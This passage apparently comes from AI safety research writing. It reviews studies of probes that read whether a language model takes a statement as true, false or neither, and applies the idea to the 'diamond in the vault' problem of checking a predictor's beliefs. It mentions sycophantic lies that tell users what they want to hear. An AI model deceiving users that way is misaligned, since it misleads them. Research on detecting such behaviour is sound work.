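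Most of these methods place a model's belief somewhere between true and false, even when it has none. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and found a separate third signal across 16 open models. They also found that models don't represent falsehood as simply the opposite of truth, and that common probes are unreliable on new data and sometimes do worse than just asking the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, didn't work on those five.

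A third category, "neither", would be useful to the owner of the vault. A probe limited to "diamond" and "no diamond" will output one of them even if the predictor has never represented anything beyond the picture. With the third category, the probe could indicate that the predictor has no belief about the stone. Researchers would still have to choose examples of "neither" to train it on. For the vault, they would need to know when a predictor that expects a glittering stone has a belief about diamonds.
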